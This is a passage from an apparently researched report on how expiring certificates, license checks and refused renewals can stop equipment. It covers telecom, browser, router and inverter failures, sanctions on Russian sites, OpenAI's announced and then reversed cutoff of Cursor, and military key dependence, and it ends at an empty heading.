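Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), published on the day of the failure, said that an initial analysis indicated that "the main issue" was an expired certificate and that a complete analysis was still in progress. ITPro's *O2 outage* reported that O2 had promised a joint review with Ericsson. Neither the complete analysis nor the joint review appears to have been made public, so SoftBank's slides remain the best available explanation of the mechanism.

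Some engineers object to the idea of a main cause. Everything Sysadmin's *Was the root cause of the O2 outage really an expired certificate?* argues that failures have contributing factors, never a single root cause. It lists other candidates, including that nobody monitored the expiry date and that the supplier hadn't documented all the maintenance its product needed. A few of its suggestions fit this case badly, such as complicated renewal procedures, because O2 had no procedure for renewing a certificate it didn't know about.

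The Japanese evidence supports the general point. If the switch had kept running when its monitor failed, the same expiry would have produced only a warning. SoftBank began working with the supplier to make that change, so that only faults that threaten service would trigger a restart. If the two centres had run different software, one could have taken over from the other. SoftBank later added standby switches from a second manufacturer for this reason, although panel members warned that mixing suppliers makes a network more complicated and introduces new risks.

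Still, only the certificate explains why the networks of separate companies on different continents failed within minutes of each other. The other factors determined how bad the failure was and how long it lasted. They matter as much as the expiry date to anyone assessing a supplier's power to stop equipment, because an expiring certificate gives the supplier very little power over a system that tolerates expiry better.

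### From an accident to a deliberate refusal

Ericsson's switches failed closed, and the operators had no other source of valid credentials. SoftBank got around the check by installing an older version of the software that had no certificate to expire, which worked in under two hours once the engineers had decided to try it. An older version may lack functions that the operator has come to use, and the ministry tells operators to plan for that in its revised guidance.

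A supplier that wanted to keep control would stop owners from going back to earlier software, for example by putting the check into every version it shipped or by building equipment that rejects older versions. An owner assessing its exposure therefore needs to know whether it can reinstall an earlier version without the supplier's approval, and whether that version also expires.

Both operators also had Ericsson's help. O2 needed 12 hours to find a fix with Ericsson's support engineers on the line, and would presumably have needed longer if Ericsson had refused to help. It is less clear how much the help mattered to SoftBank. Ericsson gave it the useful news that operators abroad had failed too, but SoftBank would have heard about failures on that scale anyway, and the software that restored service was already on its own server.

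There is no evidence in the record that anyone intended the failure. Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, apologised the same day and said that the company was withdrawing the faulty software. Ericsson also stood to lose money, since Afifi-Sabet reported in *O2 outage* that Telefónica would demand millions in compensation.

Ericsson also could not have used this certificate to single out one operator. Every copy of the affected software had the same expiry date, so the software failed at both O2 and SoftBank. Some customers were unaffected, including the Australian operator Telstra, according to what it told iTnews. But Ericsson attributed the failures to two software versions and gave no sign that it had chosen between customers. To stop only one operator, a supplier would need to give each operator a separate certificate or send replacement software to all the others before the expiry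 date.

No operator had asked for a renewal, so the case can't show how a supplier behaves when it has a reason to refuse one. A hard-coded certificate is closer to a timer that starts when the software ships than to a renewal that a supplier can refuse. The failure is strong evidence that an end date can stop critical equipment in several countries at once, even when the owners don't know the date exists, but it is no evidence that a supplier would choose to do this or could do it to one customer alone.

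The Japanese experts considered deliberate misuse. Hitoshi Aida, who chaired the ministry's network committee, said that malicious code hidden in a switch could have the same effect as Ericsson's mistake, and that moving the clock forward would not reliably expose it. A certificate stays expired, so a test set to any later date will reveal the problem. One member of the accident panel gave the example of code that acts only on Christmas, which would pass a test set to any other day.

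## Other accidental failures caused by expiry and license checks

An expiry date stopped Ericsson's switches everywhere at once. Some other machines keep working past the date until somebody restarts them, and others lose only future updates.

Five accidental failures show how much the effects of expiry and license checks depend on design. In August 2008, a license check stopped customers of VMware's ESX software from starting virtual machines, the simulated computers that it runs on a shared physical server. In May 2019, Mozilla's Firefox browser disabled most of its add-ons. In April 2023, SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service went down worldwide. The next month, Cisco's vEdge routers, which connect a company's offices, began to lose contact with the central controllers that direct them. In March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecast, which plays video from a phone on a television,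 stopped working for many owners.

| System | What expired | What made the check | What stopped | Time to repair | Could owners repair it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware ESX, 2008 | A date limit in the license code | The server | Starting, resuming and moving virtual machines | Patch by the next day, full replacement within two days | Yes, by setting the clock back, with serious side effects |
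| Firefox add-ons, 2019 | An intermediate certificate | The browser, about once a day | Almost all add-ons | About 9 hours to the main fix, 20 days to the last one | Mostly not |
| Starlink, 2023 | A ground-station certificate | Not public | Internet service worldwide | Several hours | No |
| Cisco vEdge, 2023 | A root certificate | The controllers, and apparently the router at start-up | Contact with controllers, then traffic | First fixes within about two days | No |
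| Chromecast, 2025 | An intermediate certificate | Not clear from Google's statements | Playing video and setting up devices | Up to about 11 days | Only with unofficial workarounds |

### Dates that nobody was watching

VMware's expiry date was in a software update rather than a certificate. Strazzere (2008), in *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More*, reproduced a letter in which the company's chief executive, Paul Maritz, explained that trial versions of the update contained a time limit to make sure customers ended up on the finished version. VMware forgot to switch it off before release. The check used each server's own clock and took effect at midnight on 12 August, so Australia had the problem first (Route Fifty, *VMware CEO apologizes for faulty patch*, 2008).

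A public root certificate used by Cisco's vEdge routers expired at 06:57 UTC on 9 May 2023. Cisco's *Identify vEdge Certificate Expired on May 9th 2023* reproduces a status report that lists the router's own certificate, lower in the same chain, as "expired", although its end date is in January 2038. An owner who had checked only that certificate would have expected nearly 15 more years of service.

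Firefox accepts only add-ons with a signature that leads back to Mozilla's root certificate, and nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons shared one intermediate certificate. Mozilla had known when that certificate would expire since issuing it two years earlier, according to Mooney in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*. Staff had already generated a replacement, according to Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*. But the teams that ran the signing servers saw no urgency, because they believed that Firefox ignored such expiry dates.

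They were half right, because after an earlier outage programmers had turned off the date check for each add-on's individual certificate, but a shared software library still checked the intermediate one. Nobody caught the mistake because, as Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) acknowledges, the test plan did not cover how the browser would behave on future dates. To prevent this failure, Mozilla needed an accurate account of which programs enforced expiry dates, since a list of the dates would not have been enough.

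Starlink's customers could not have checked the expiry date, because the certificate was at SpaceX's ground stations, which connect its satellites to the internet. Data Center Dynamics' *SpaceX Starlink outage caused by expired ground station certificates* quotes Elon Musk's brief explanation, which included a promise to look for other "single-point vulnerabilities". Callan and Soroko, in *Root Causes 297*, date his first post to 7 April, while Data Center Dynamics gives 8 April, perhaps because of time zones. SpaceX doesn't seem to have published a fuller account, so the case shows only that one lapse by a supplier can interrupt a global service.

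Thomson (2025) reported that the Chromecast certificate expired on 9 March 2025 after ten years, and that owners began to see an "untrusted device" error. Ten years had probably seemed like a long time when Google created the certificate, but many of the devices were still in use when it expired.

### Failures that waited for a restart

The check stopped VMware's customers from starting a virtual machine, waking a suspended one or moving one to another server, but machines that were already running kept working. *VMWare ESX 3.5u2 Errors* (Ullrich, 2008) therefore advised owners not to touch affected servers until VMware had a solution. *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems* (Ferguson, 2008) later reported that running machines had shut down at midnight. But VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) describes only failures to start or move machines,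 and a user reported in eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008) that running machines were fine.

Cisco's routers could also keep working for a limited time after their certificates expired, because of a grace period designed for lost connections. A router that loses contact with its controllers keeps following the last instructions it received, for 12 hours by default and seven days at most, according to training slides from Cisco (2023). Restarting the router ended the grace period, and the router could not then rejoin the network. Cisco told customers to avoid restarts and even routine policy changes.

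Google likewise warned Chromecast owners not to perform a factory reset because it would make recovery harder, as CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* (2025) reports. Some owners had already tried it. Most people first try turning a faulty device off and on again, so an expiry problem can spread through owners' attempts to fix it.

Firefox failed gradually for a different reason. Each browser checked its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at its own time of day, so some users lost them immediately and others much later. Mozilla used the delay to send out a temporary change that suppressed the check, about six hours after the expiry according to Mooney. If checks were spread evenly over the day, a quarter of continuously running browsers would have disabled their add-ons by then. Each browser looked for such changes only every six hours,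 so it would have received this one three hours later on average, which raises the estimate to about three-eighths. The rest could have kept their add-ons if they accepted changes through this channel.

An issuer that deliberately refuses renewal would have less control over a machine that checks only at start-up. The owner could delay the effect by leaving the machine on, though a crash, a power cut or a software update would eventually force a restart. Owners of equipment that is usually switched off would get no such delay.

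### Getting the repair to the machines

Making a new certificate was the smaller part of the work. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), by its chief technology officer, Eric Rescorla, gives the clearest account of the rest. Mozilla kept its root key offline for safety, so an engineer had to drive to where it was stored. The team then produced several certificates that weren't quite right, and each took an hour or two to test.

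The new certificate had the same name and public key as the expired one, so existing signatures on add-ons still matched it and Mozilla did not have to sign 15,000 add-ons again. Firefox only had to find the new certificate when it looked for a valid chain. Mozilla put the certificate inside an add-on, signed that add-on with the new certificate, and sent it out through a system it normally used for experiments.

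Mozilla began sending out the fix less than nine hours after its team started work, and most users had it six to twelve hours later. It could not reach people who had opted out of experiments or data collection, used Android, or ran very old versions of the browser. Some users lost data that their add-ons had stored. Mozilla eventually offered separate fixes for versions as old as Firefox 47, and Mooney dates the last fix to 24 May.

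Cisco's customers first had to install new software on their controllers. Routers that had not restarted then reconnected by themselves, though they still needed an upgrade before their next restart. If a router had restarted, someone with separate access to it, for instance through a cable, had to set its clock to a date before the expiry, wait a few minutes for it to read its own identity, let it reconnect, and then correct the time.

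The CyberWire's *Cisco vEdge SD-WAN devices subject to bricking after expired certificates are reloaded* (2023) reported on 11 May that fixes were arriving. Cisco was still changing its instructions on 15 May because some of the versions it had first recommended could trigger unrelated faults. Customers with older software and a large controller database had to ask Cisco for help before upgrading. A hurried repair can introduce new problems, even with the supplier's full support.

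Google faced a similar problem, made harder by its larger scale. In the support thread started by Google (2025), one user said his workplace took about 30 minutes to update expired certificates. Another guessed that Google might have to update 100 million, though nobody in the thread had a reliable number. Google sent a firmware update to devices that were still online. Owners who had reset theirs also had to wait for a new version of the phone app, according to Lon.TV's *2nd Generation Chromecast DRM Certs Expired*. Google last edited its notice on 20 March, 11 days after the failure.

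SpaceX restored service within hours, presumably because it controlled the equipment with the expired certificate. A supplier that deliberately lets a credential lapse can restore service quickly if the credential is on its own server, but may need days if it is on the customer's machine.

### What owners could do without the maker

VMware's customers could get round the check in a few minutes by setting the clock back, because the server checked the date by itself. They first had to turn off the service that kept the clock correct. VMware warned that setting the clock back could break databases, mail servers and other systems that took the time from the server. VMware itself could not lift the check remotely, and said in its notice that there was no "licensing backdoor" it could open as an emergency measure.

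The same trick failed when a customer tried it on a Cisco test router. The customer wrote on Cisco Community (2023) that the certificate's status changed to valid but the router did not reconnect to the controllers. The controllers probably judged the certificate by their own clocks. The trick worked in Cisco's official repair only after Cisco had changed the controllers' software.

Mozilla also considered a version of Firefox that would check certificates against a different date. Because Firefox's source code is public, a capable organisation could have built such a version without Mozilla's help, although most users could not. Mensfeld (2025) published workarounds for the Chromecast that involved changing system settings, and warned that Google had not endorsed them. Starlink's customers had nothing comparable to try, because the fault was in SpaceX's ground stations.

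These differences would matter more if the refusal were deliberate, because the supplier would not be working on a fix. VMware's customers could have kept using a false date for as long as they could tolerate it. Cisco's customers would have had to alter or replace the controllers' software themselves, because a customer that hosts its own controllers doesn't necessarily control the rule they apply.

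### The Secure Boot expiry of 2026

Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates protect far more machines than any of these products, but Microsoft expected their expiry to cause much less disruption. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates* (2026) gives 24 June as the expiry date of the 2011 certificate that lets Microsoft change a PC's lists of allowed and blocked software. A certificate used to approve start-up software was due to expire on 27 June, and others in October.

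The start-up program on an older PC already carries a signature that the PC's firmware, its built-in software, accepts. Microsoft promised that such a PC would still start, which implies that the firmware does not reject the program when the certificate expires. But a PC that has never received Microsoft's 2023 certificates can't verify later start-up programs or additions to the list of blocked software if they are signed under those certificates.

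Some people expected more serious effects. In a question session that Microsoft (2026) held in February, one answer was that Secure Boot protection would "no longer be active" on affected machines. A Microsoft employee then gave the narrower description from the company's documents. Nothing would change on machines with Secure Boot turned off.

Most PCs sold since 2024 already had the new certificates, and Microsoft planned to deliver them to most others through Windows updates. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft just issued a Secure Boot warning for 2026*, PCs with unsupported versions of Windows would not receive them and would be left in what Microsoft calls a "degraded security state".

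Microsoft made these forecasts before June. If many machines had failed to start, it would have been hard to overlook, and there appear to be no reports of this as of early October 2026. The loss of future protection is much harder to observe, because it would become visible only if attackers exploited a flaw that only updated machines could block.

A supplier that withheld certificates of this kind would not stop computers on a chosen day, but the gradual loss of protection might still be serious for a hospital or an army.

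### How common such failures are

These incidents are not enough to estimate how often expiry stops equipment. They became known because they affected many people or because the maker published an account, while successful renewals go unreported. Calculating a rate would require counting the credentials in use as well as the failures. Surveys by companies that sell certificate management would be a weak substitute because those companies benefit from alarming results.

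The makers' records show that the problem recurs. Cisco's *Field Notices* lists two expired-certificate problems in October 2024 for the product family that includes the vEdge. Cisco documented a third in May 2023, a fourth in September 2021, and a fifth in a July 2021 warning about certificates installed at the factory. The total may partly reflect Cisco's willingness to publish such notices, so it would be unfair to conclude that competitors do better.

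Mozilla had a similar experience. The fix for its earlier outage contributed to the confusion behind the 2019 failure, and the 2019 replacement certificate was due to expire in 2025. Saint-Andre and Miller treated 2025 as the deadline for a proper solution. It's reasonable to conclude that competent engineering organisations make this mistake repeatedly, but not to estimate a percentage.

### What separates a nuisance from a shutdown

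Two of Cisco's failures come close to a controlled comparison. One involved Cisco routers that can pass customers' DNS requests, which look up the numerical address for a website's name, to a security service called Umbrella. The certificate that routers used to register with this service expired on 30 September 2021. Cisco reported that the routers failed to register and then dropped all later DNS requests from users. Without DNS, most people effectively lose internet access.

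In September 2024, a certificate that did the same job expired. This time users' requests still got answers, and running routers were unaffected until they restarted, according to Cisco. The maker and the function were the same in both years, so the difference in severity came mainly from what happened after the check failed. Failing open is not always safer, because it may remove the protection the check provides. But a designer can often let the extra function fail without stopping the basic one.

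A grace period helps only if it lasts until the repair is installed. With the default setting, a vEdge router that lost contact with its controllers at the moment of expiry would have stopped passing traffic 12 hours later. Reports of available fixes date from two days after the expiry. With the maximum setting of seven days, the same router could have kept working until its owner installed a fix, as long as nobody restarted it. The repair must also arrive by a route that doesn't depend on the expired credential. Mozilla still had such a route to most users, but someone had to reach a restarted vEdge by other means.

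Designers can also have a system check that a device is genuine without checking the date. Cisco installs an identity certificate in each device at the factory, and nobody can change it afterwards. Some of these certificates were nearing their expiry dates, after which controllers would have refused to let the devices join a network. Cisco (2021) changed its software to accept expired factory certificates that were otherwise valid. Customers who installed the new software in time could keep using the same hardware after the certificates expired.

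VMware made a similar choice after its own failure. Ferguson reports that the company removed time limits from all maintenance releases of its products for large organisations and promised to stop using them elsewhere. To make their customers' equipment more reliable, both companies gave up a possible way of stopping it. A supplier that wanted to keep that power would have to accept a higher risk of accidents. It would tie the check to the machine's main function, repeat it often, allow only a short grace period, and run it where the customer could not change the clock or the software.

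## Cases in which renewal or access was refused on purpose

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, several certificate issuers chose to stop serving Russian websites, whereas the suppliers in all the failures above wanted their customers' equipment to work again. Researchers could follow the results in public records. Three other disputes concern trains made by the Polish company Newag, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye, and OpenAI's models in the programming tool Cursor. Newag and Deye deny the accusations against them. OpenAI publicly announced a cutoff and then dropped it.

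### Certificates for Russian websites

*Where .ru?* (Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) recounts that on 1 March 2022, Ukraine's deputy prime minister wrote to ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, asking it to cancel Russian domains such as .ru and to support revoking every certificate for them. Certificate issuers ended up making their own decisions.

To find out what each issuer did, Jonker and colleagues used the public logs in which issuers record the certificates they sign. They collected every certificate logged from 1 January to 15 May 2022 that named a site under .ru or its Cyrillic counterpart, .рф, and sorted them by issuer and date. They compared the weeks before the invasion, the month up to 26 March, and the period after that, when they counted sanctions as in effect. They also compiled 107 domains from American and British sanctions lists.

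Six of the ten largest issuers for Russian sites stopped issuing certificates for them. A few still appeared afterwards, probably because the issuers had forgotten to block their lesser-known brands. DigiCert, for example, also issues certificates as RapidSSL and GeoTrust. But Russian sites didn't run short of certificates. Issuers signed about 130,000 a day for them before the invasion and about 115,000 a day in both later periods.

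Let's Encrypt, a free American issuer, filled most of the gap. Its share of new certificates rose from 91.6% before the invasion to 98.1% in the following month and 99.2% after 26 March. DigiCert was second before the invasion, with 3.4%. After 26 March, the Japanese issuer GlobalSign was second with 0.5%, followed by Google with 0.2%. All other issuers together signed 422 certificates in that period.

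These shares overstate how much Russian sites relied on Let's Encrypt before the war, because sites have to replace its 90-day certificates often. If every other issuer's certificates had lasted the 398 days then allowed, Let's Encrypt would have issued about 71% of the certificates valid at any time. On the same assumption, the shares after 26 March would raise that figure to about 97% once the older certificates had expired.

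If an issuer only stops issuing certificates, its existing ones remain valid until they expire. A Russian company that bought a certificate just before the invasion could have used it for up to 13 months while it looked for another issuer. DigiCert and Sectigo also revoked every certificate they had issued to sanctioned organisations, 308 and 164 respectively. Across all Russian sites, DigiCert revoked less than 1% of its certificates and Sectigo about 5%. Let's Encrypt revoked 1.2% of its roughly 16,000 certificates for sanctioned domains, and the site owners may have requested some of those revocations while trying out different issuers.

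The study counted revocations, not failed visits. Since many browsers fail open when they can't check a certificate's status, some visitors probably noticed nothing.

Sanctions gave issuers a legal reason to drop the listed organisations, but not Russian websites in general. Kolkman (2022) noted in *Two Months of War* that the G7 governments had declared access to internet infrastructure exempt. On 22 April the US Treasury also issued a formal exception for a range of internet services, after which Jonker and colleagues saw no clear change in what issuers did. Their certificate data end three weeks later, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with issuers having left for their own reasons, such as reputation or the difficulty of checking each customer.

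### Russia's own issuer

Most Russian sites did not need a Russian replacement because they could still get certificates from a foreign issuer. RU-CENTER, a large Russian domain name seller, advised customers in sanctioned industries to buy from GlobalSign.

The Russian Ministry of Digital Development announced its own certification authority in March 2022. Jonker and colleagues thought the timing was related to DigiCert's revocation of a certificate belonging to VTB, a large sanctioned bank. Browsers accept a site's certificate only if they trust the authority behind it. Two Russian browsers, Yandex Browser and VK's Atom, were to trust the ministry's authority, but the major international browsers did not. Russians who used those had to switch browsers or install the ministry's root certificate by hand.

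Users have good reasons to hesitate before installing such a root certificate. A trusted root authority can sign a certificate for any website, so the ministry would have been technically able to impersonate a foreign bank or email service to anyone who accepted its root. It also kept its certificates out of the public logs, where outsiders could have spotted a false one.

Few sites used the new issuer at first. Jonker and colleagues looked for its certificates in daily scans of the whole internet and had found only 170 by 15 May, about two months after the announcement, though the scans could have missed some. Thirty-six of the 170 protected sanctioned domains, equivalent to about a third of the sanctions list, so the ministry's customers included many of the organisations with the most to fear from foreign issuers.

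Russian sites replaced another foreign service much faster. On 3 March, the Swedish company Netnod stopped providing name servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, for 76,000 Russian domains. Those domains quickly moved to servers entirely inside Russia. A certificate issuer is harder to replace than a name server because every machine that checks the new issuer's certificates has to accept that issuer, including machines whose software comes from abroad.

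Let's Encrypt kept issuing certificates to Russian sites, so the effect of losing the largest issuer was never tested. Jonker and colleagues called its near-complete control of the Russian market "startling", because the organisation is subject to American law and export controls. If it had stopped issuing to Russian sites, all its certificates for them would have expired within 90 days, and the sites would have had to turn to the two remaining foreign issuers or to the ministry. Russia's experience in 2022 is therefore little evidence of what would happen if every issuer refused at once, or if the only issuer for a piece of equipment refused.

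### Newag's trains

Some of Newag's Impuls passenger trains broke down without an obvious cause, often after an independent workshop had serviced them. One such workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), and a group of security researchers called Dragon Sector examined the trains, and the story became public in late 2023.

Krechetov and Savenkova's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* says the researchers reported finding undocumented locking code in the trains' software. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025) describes the alleged mechanism as "parts-pairing", in which the software would disable a train after a repair that the maker hadn't authorised. According to The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag*, Newag called the accusations slander and part of an illegal "black PR" campaign by competitors. The company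 also demanded that the repaired trains be taken out of service on safety grounds.

Newag sued SPS and the researchers for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million). The case opened in Warsaw on 28 August 2024. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the trains' downtime. Polish prosecutors and the competition authority had also taken up the matter.

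Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that Newag conceded in the lawsuit that the researchers had not modified the trains' software. If so, the researchers cannot have planted the locks they described, and they got the trains running again with Newag's software still in place. The concession doesn't settle who wrote the code or what it was for. Both sides also have money at stake, since SPS competes with Newag for maintenance work.

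If the researchers are right, Newag could disable trains it had already sold without relying on any credential that the owner could inspect. Testing with the clock set forward would have revealed the problem with Ericsson's certificate, but it wouldn't expose a lock triggered by an unauthorised repair. The train operators got their trains back because the researchers were able to reverse-engineer the software, and Newag then sued them for it.

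### Deye's inverters

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that household appliances use. Some Deye inverters in the United States stopped working on 15 November 2024, according to Borncity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* (2024). Four days later, EG4 Electronics (2024) and its partner Luxpowertek, which sell inverters in the same market, published a statement about the "unauthorized disabling" of homeowners' units. They said messages on the affected systems had referred to exclusivity agreements.

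The reference makes sense given how Deye sells in America. It makes inverters for Sol-Ark, a Texas company that sells them under its own brand, and a safety certificate published by Sol-Ark (2023) lists Deye's factory in Ningbo as the place of manufacture. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, a thread on an installers' forum, solarken passed on a rumour that a firmware update had disabled counterfeit units. A reply said that they were genuine Deye inverters, imported by people who had gone around Sol-Ark's exclusive American rights. Some owners apparently did not know they had bought one of these imports.

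Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to a consumer-rights wiki run by Rossmann Group, Deye deliberately disabled internet-connected inverters that it took for unofficial imports. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters" had shown a pop-up message, all of them in the United States, and that it had not controlled or affected any device remotely. It added that its contracts forbid distributors to sell units in the United States that aren't certified to UL, the American safety standard. That restriction gives Deye a motive for blocking such units, but citing it isn't an admission that Deye did so.

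Some early reports were wrong. Borncity first repeated a claim that every Deye inverter supplied through Sol-Ark had been switched off, then corrected this to say that the shutdown had affected no Sol-Ark inverters. Its headline also includes Britain and Pakistan, which contradicts Deye's statement.

Deye's denial could be literally true even if its software stopped the inverters. A check already stored in the unit, such as one comparing its model with the country of installation, could have produced the message without a remote command. Examining identical inverters that had never been online could show whether this happened, because no remote command or update could have reached them. None of these accounts includes such a comparison, so it remains unclear who disabled the inverters and how.

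### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor helps programmers write software by sending their requests to AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and had proposed a shutoff date of 12 November.

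OpenAI's contract gave it a limited period in which to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it cancelled because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, since Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI under Musk, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated those terms. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. During that time, Cursor could keep the models it already had but would get no new ones.

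On 12 November, OpenAI extended the access instead of ending it and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, set no new deadline. The two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds newer ones, including Astra, the model whose release had worried OpenAI in August. The ban on new models seems to be the only part of the refusal that took effect, for about three months.

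OpenAI credited the reversal to technical progress by both teams and stronger protections on how customers use its models, but gave no details. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. Clubic repeats some speculation about commercial motives, such as OpenAI's wish to raise revenue before going public, but none of it is confirmed.

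A cutoff would probably not have hurt Cursor much. Its co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share at about 5% of user traffic, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). He had an interest in making the loss look small, but users had alternatives. Anthropic promised to increase the computing power behind its Claude models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Programmers who wanted OpenAI's models could install the company's coding extension or connect a personal account. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) warns that a personal account would cost extra and wouldn't work with some functions, such as automatic completion.

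OpenAI's models run on its own servers, so it could have stopped answering Cursor's requests at any moment without an expiring credential. The 76 days came from a contract. A supplier has less control over software that runs on the customer's own machines, an issue that also arose in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude.

### Notice, targets and substitutes

| Case | Notice | Basis for the refusal | Target | Substitute | Method |
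|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian sites in general | Whatever time was left on the certificate | The issuer's own choice | Sites with Russian addresses | Other issuers, available at once | Expiry |
| Sanctioned Russian sites | Unclear | Sanctions | Organisations on official lists | Other issuers, or the ministry's within weeks | Revocation |
| Newag (disputed) | None | None claimed | Trains serviced by others | None until researchers had analysed the software | Alleged lock in the train |
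| Deye (disputed) | None reported | Possibly sales contracts | Suspected unofficial imports | A different inverter | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Cursor | 76 days | Contract clause on change of ownership | One customer | Other models, available at once | Threat to block access |

Ericsson could not have used its shared certificate to stop one operator and spare another. Web issuers such as DigiCert could easily revoke one customer's certificate and keep serving the others, because every certificate names the site it belongs to. An owner can therefore assess whether a supplier could single it out by checking whether other customers use the same credentials.

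How quickly a target recovers depends largely on who controls the check. Browsers trusted many certificate issuers, and Cursor worked with many models, so a target refused by one supplier could switch to another. If the accusations against Newag and Deye are correct, each maker had written both the lock and the software around it, so no other company could have authorized its trains or inverters to run. The owners had to bypass the check or replace the machine.

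The open refusals also left time for bargaining. OpenAI and SpaceX used the notice period and the extension to reach a deal. A supplier that mainly wants better terms may prefer threatening a shutdown to carrying it out. A supplier that wants a machine to stop would have reason to give no warning, since a warning gives the owner time to find a substitute.

The Russian certificates are the only case here of refused renewal in the strict sense. They are also the only case with good data, because web issuers publish the certificates they sign. Most license server operators and equipment makers publish no such records, so a refusal that a supplier passed off as a technical fault would be missing from any list like this one.

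## Weapons and military equipment that already depend on expiring keys

Armed forces regularly replace the secret keys in their radios, navigation receivers and identification equipment. Whoever supplies the keys can cut off an ally by withholding the next set. Governments publish very little about military keys, whereas web issuers record their certificates in public logs. Most of the public argument has been about the American F-35 fighter, whose foreign owners depend on the United States for much more than keys.

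### Keys that change on a schedule

A cryptoperiod is the length of time a force may use a particular key. Armies change keys for much the same reason that web certificates have expiry dates. An enemy who captures a radio with its key inside can read only the messages that key protects, and the next key change shuts the radio out.

Military radios commonly use a shared secret key to scramble and unscramble messages. When everyone else loads a new key, a unit that still has the old one can no longer understand them. Two units that both missed the change could in principle keep talking to each other, because the radios don't necessarily check a date.

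Military GPS receivers use encrypted signals that are harder to fake than the civilian signal. The United States controls both the satellites and the keys, so an old key stops working when the satellites switch to the next one. A receiver without a current key can normally fall back on the civilian signal. American troops relied on that signal in the 1990–91 Gulf War, when they bought civilian receivers because military ones were scarce, according to a reader's comment quoting Wikipedia under *Kill Switches for Weapons* (Schneier, 2014). The military then switched off the deliberate error it had been adding to the civilian signal.

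In an identification friend or foe system, a radar or another aircraft sends an encrypted challenge, and equipment on a friendly aircraft uses the current key to compute the right reply. An aircraft without that key can still fly and answer civilian air traffic control, but its own side can't confirm that it is friendly. A missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, but its pilot would still have good reason to keep away from friendly air defences.

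In all three cases, the equipment keeps running after the key changes but loses its protected link to other equipment. Losing that link can keep an air force out of a joint operation, though it would matter less to a country defending its own territory with its own radios.

In the United States, the National Security Agency is responsible for the keys that protect classified military communications. Allies rely on American keys for functions they share with American forces, including military GPS. NATO distributes keys for alliance networks, and a country that builds its own encryption equipment can make the keys for it. If the United States refused to supply new keys, how soon an ally lost the shared functions would depend on how many future keys it already held. Governments have good reason to keep secret how long each key stays valid and how many keys are in reserve.

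### The F-35's logistics network

The F-35, a stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin, relies on a computer network called ALIS (Autonomic Logistics Information System), which the Pentagon is gradually replacing with ODIN (Operational Data Integrated Network). The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2024), describes servers at three levels: the squadron, the country and the whole programme. A squadron's servers help it plan flights, find faults, track how much life is left in critical parts, manage repairs and order supplies. These servers must exchange data with the higher levels to do all of this fully.

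ALIS has three levels, with a single hub at Lockheed Martin in Fort Worth, Texas, at the top. Its replacement, ODIN, has faster hardware and is meant to allow more frequent updates, but it keeps the same three levels, so the switch will not by itself make foreign squadrons less dependent on the United States.

Defense News' *Could Connectivity Failure Ground F-35?* (2016) reports that a squadron can work without the network for about 30 days, storing its data locally and uploading it when the connection returns. The article does not suggest that aircraft stop flying after that, as they might if this were a license's grace period. In 2016, programme officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that without a fully working ALIS the F-35 could not fly as often as intended.

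In August 2023, American testers took an F-35A squadron's unclassified server offline and maintained four aircraft using only rugged laptops. The unit flew this way for six flying days, then spent three more copying its records back into the system. According to DOT&E, the maintainers found Lockheed Martin's instructions useful but incomplete, and the testers recommended more detailed instructions, forms and tools.

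The test was harder than a political cutoff in one respect, because the unit lost its own server, which a foreign squadron would presumably keep if Washington disconnected it from the hub. But the unit also knew the date in advance, had time to prepare and could reconnect at the end, which made the test easier. It covered six flying days, far short of 30 calendar days and even further short of the months that a serious dispute between allies might last. No foreign partner took part in this round of testing.

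DOT&E called the test limited and recommended that the team complete it. DOT&E's later article, *F-35 Lightning II*, covers the fiscal year to September 2025 and reports no further test of disconnected operation.

### The "kill switch" dispute

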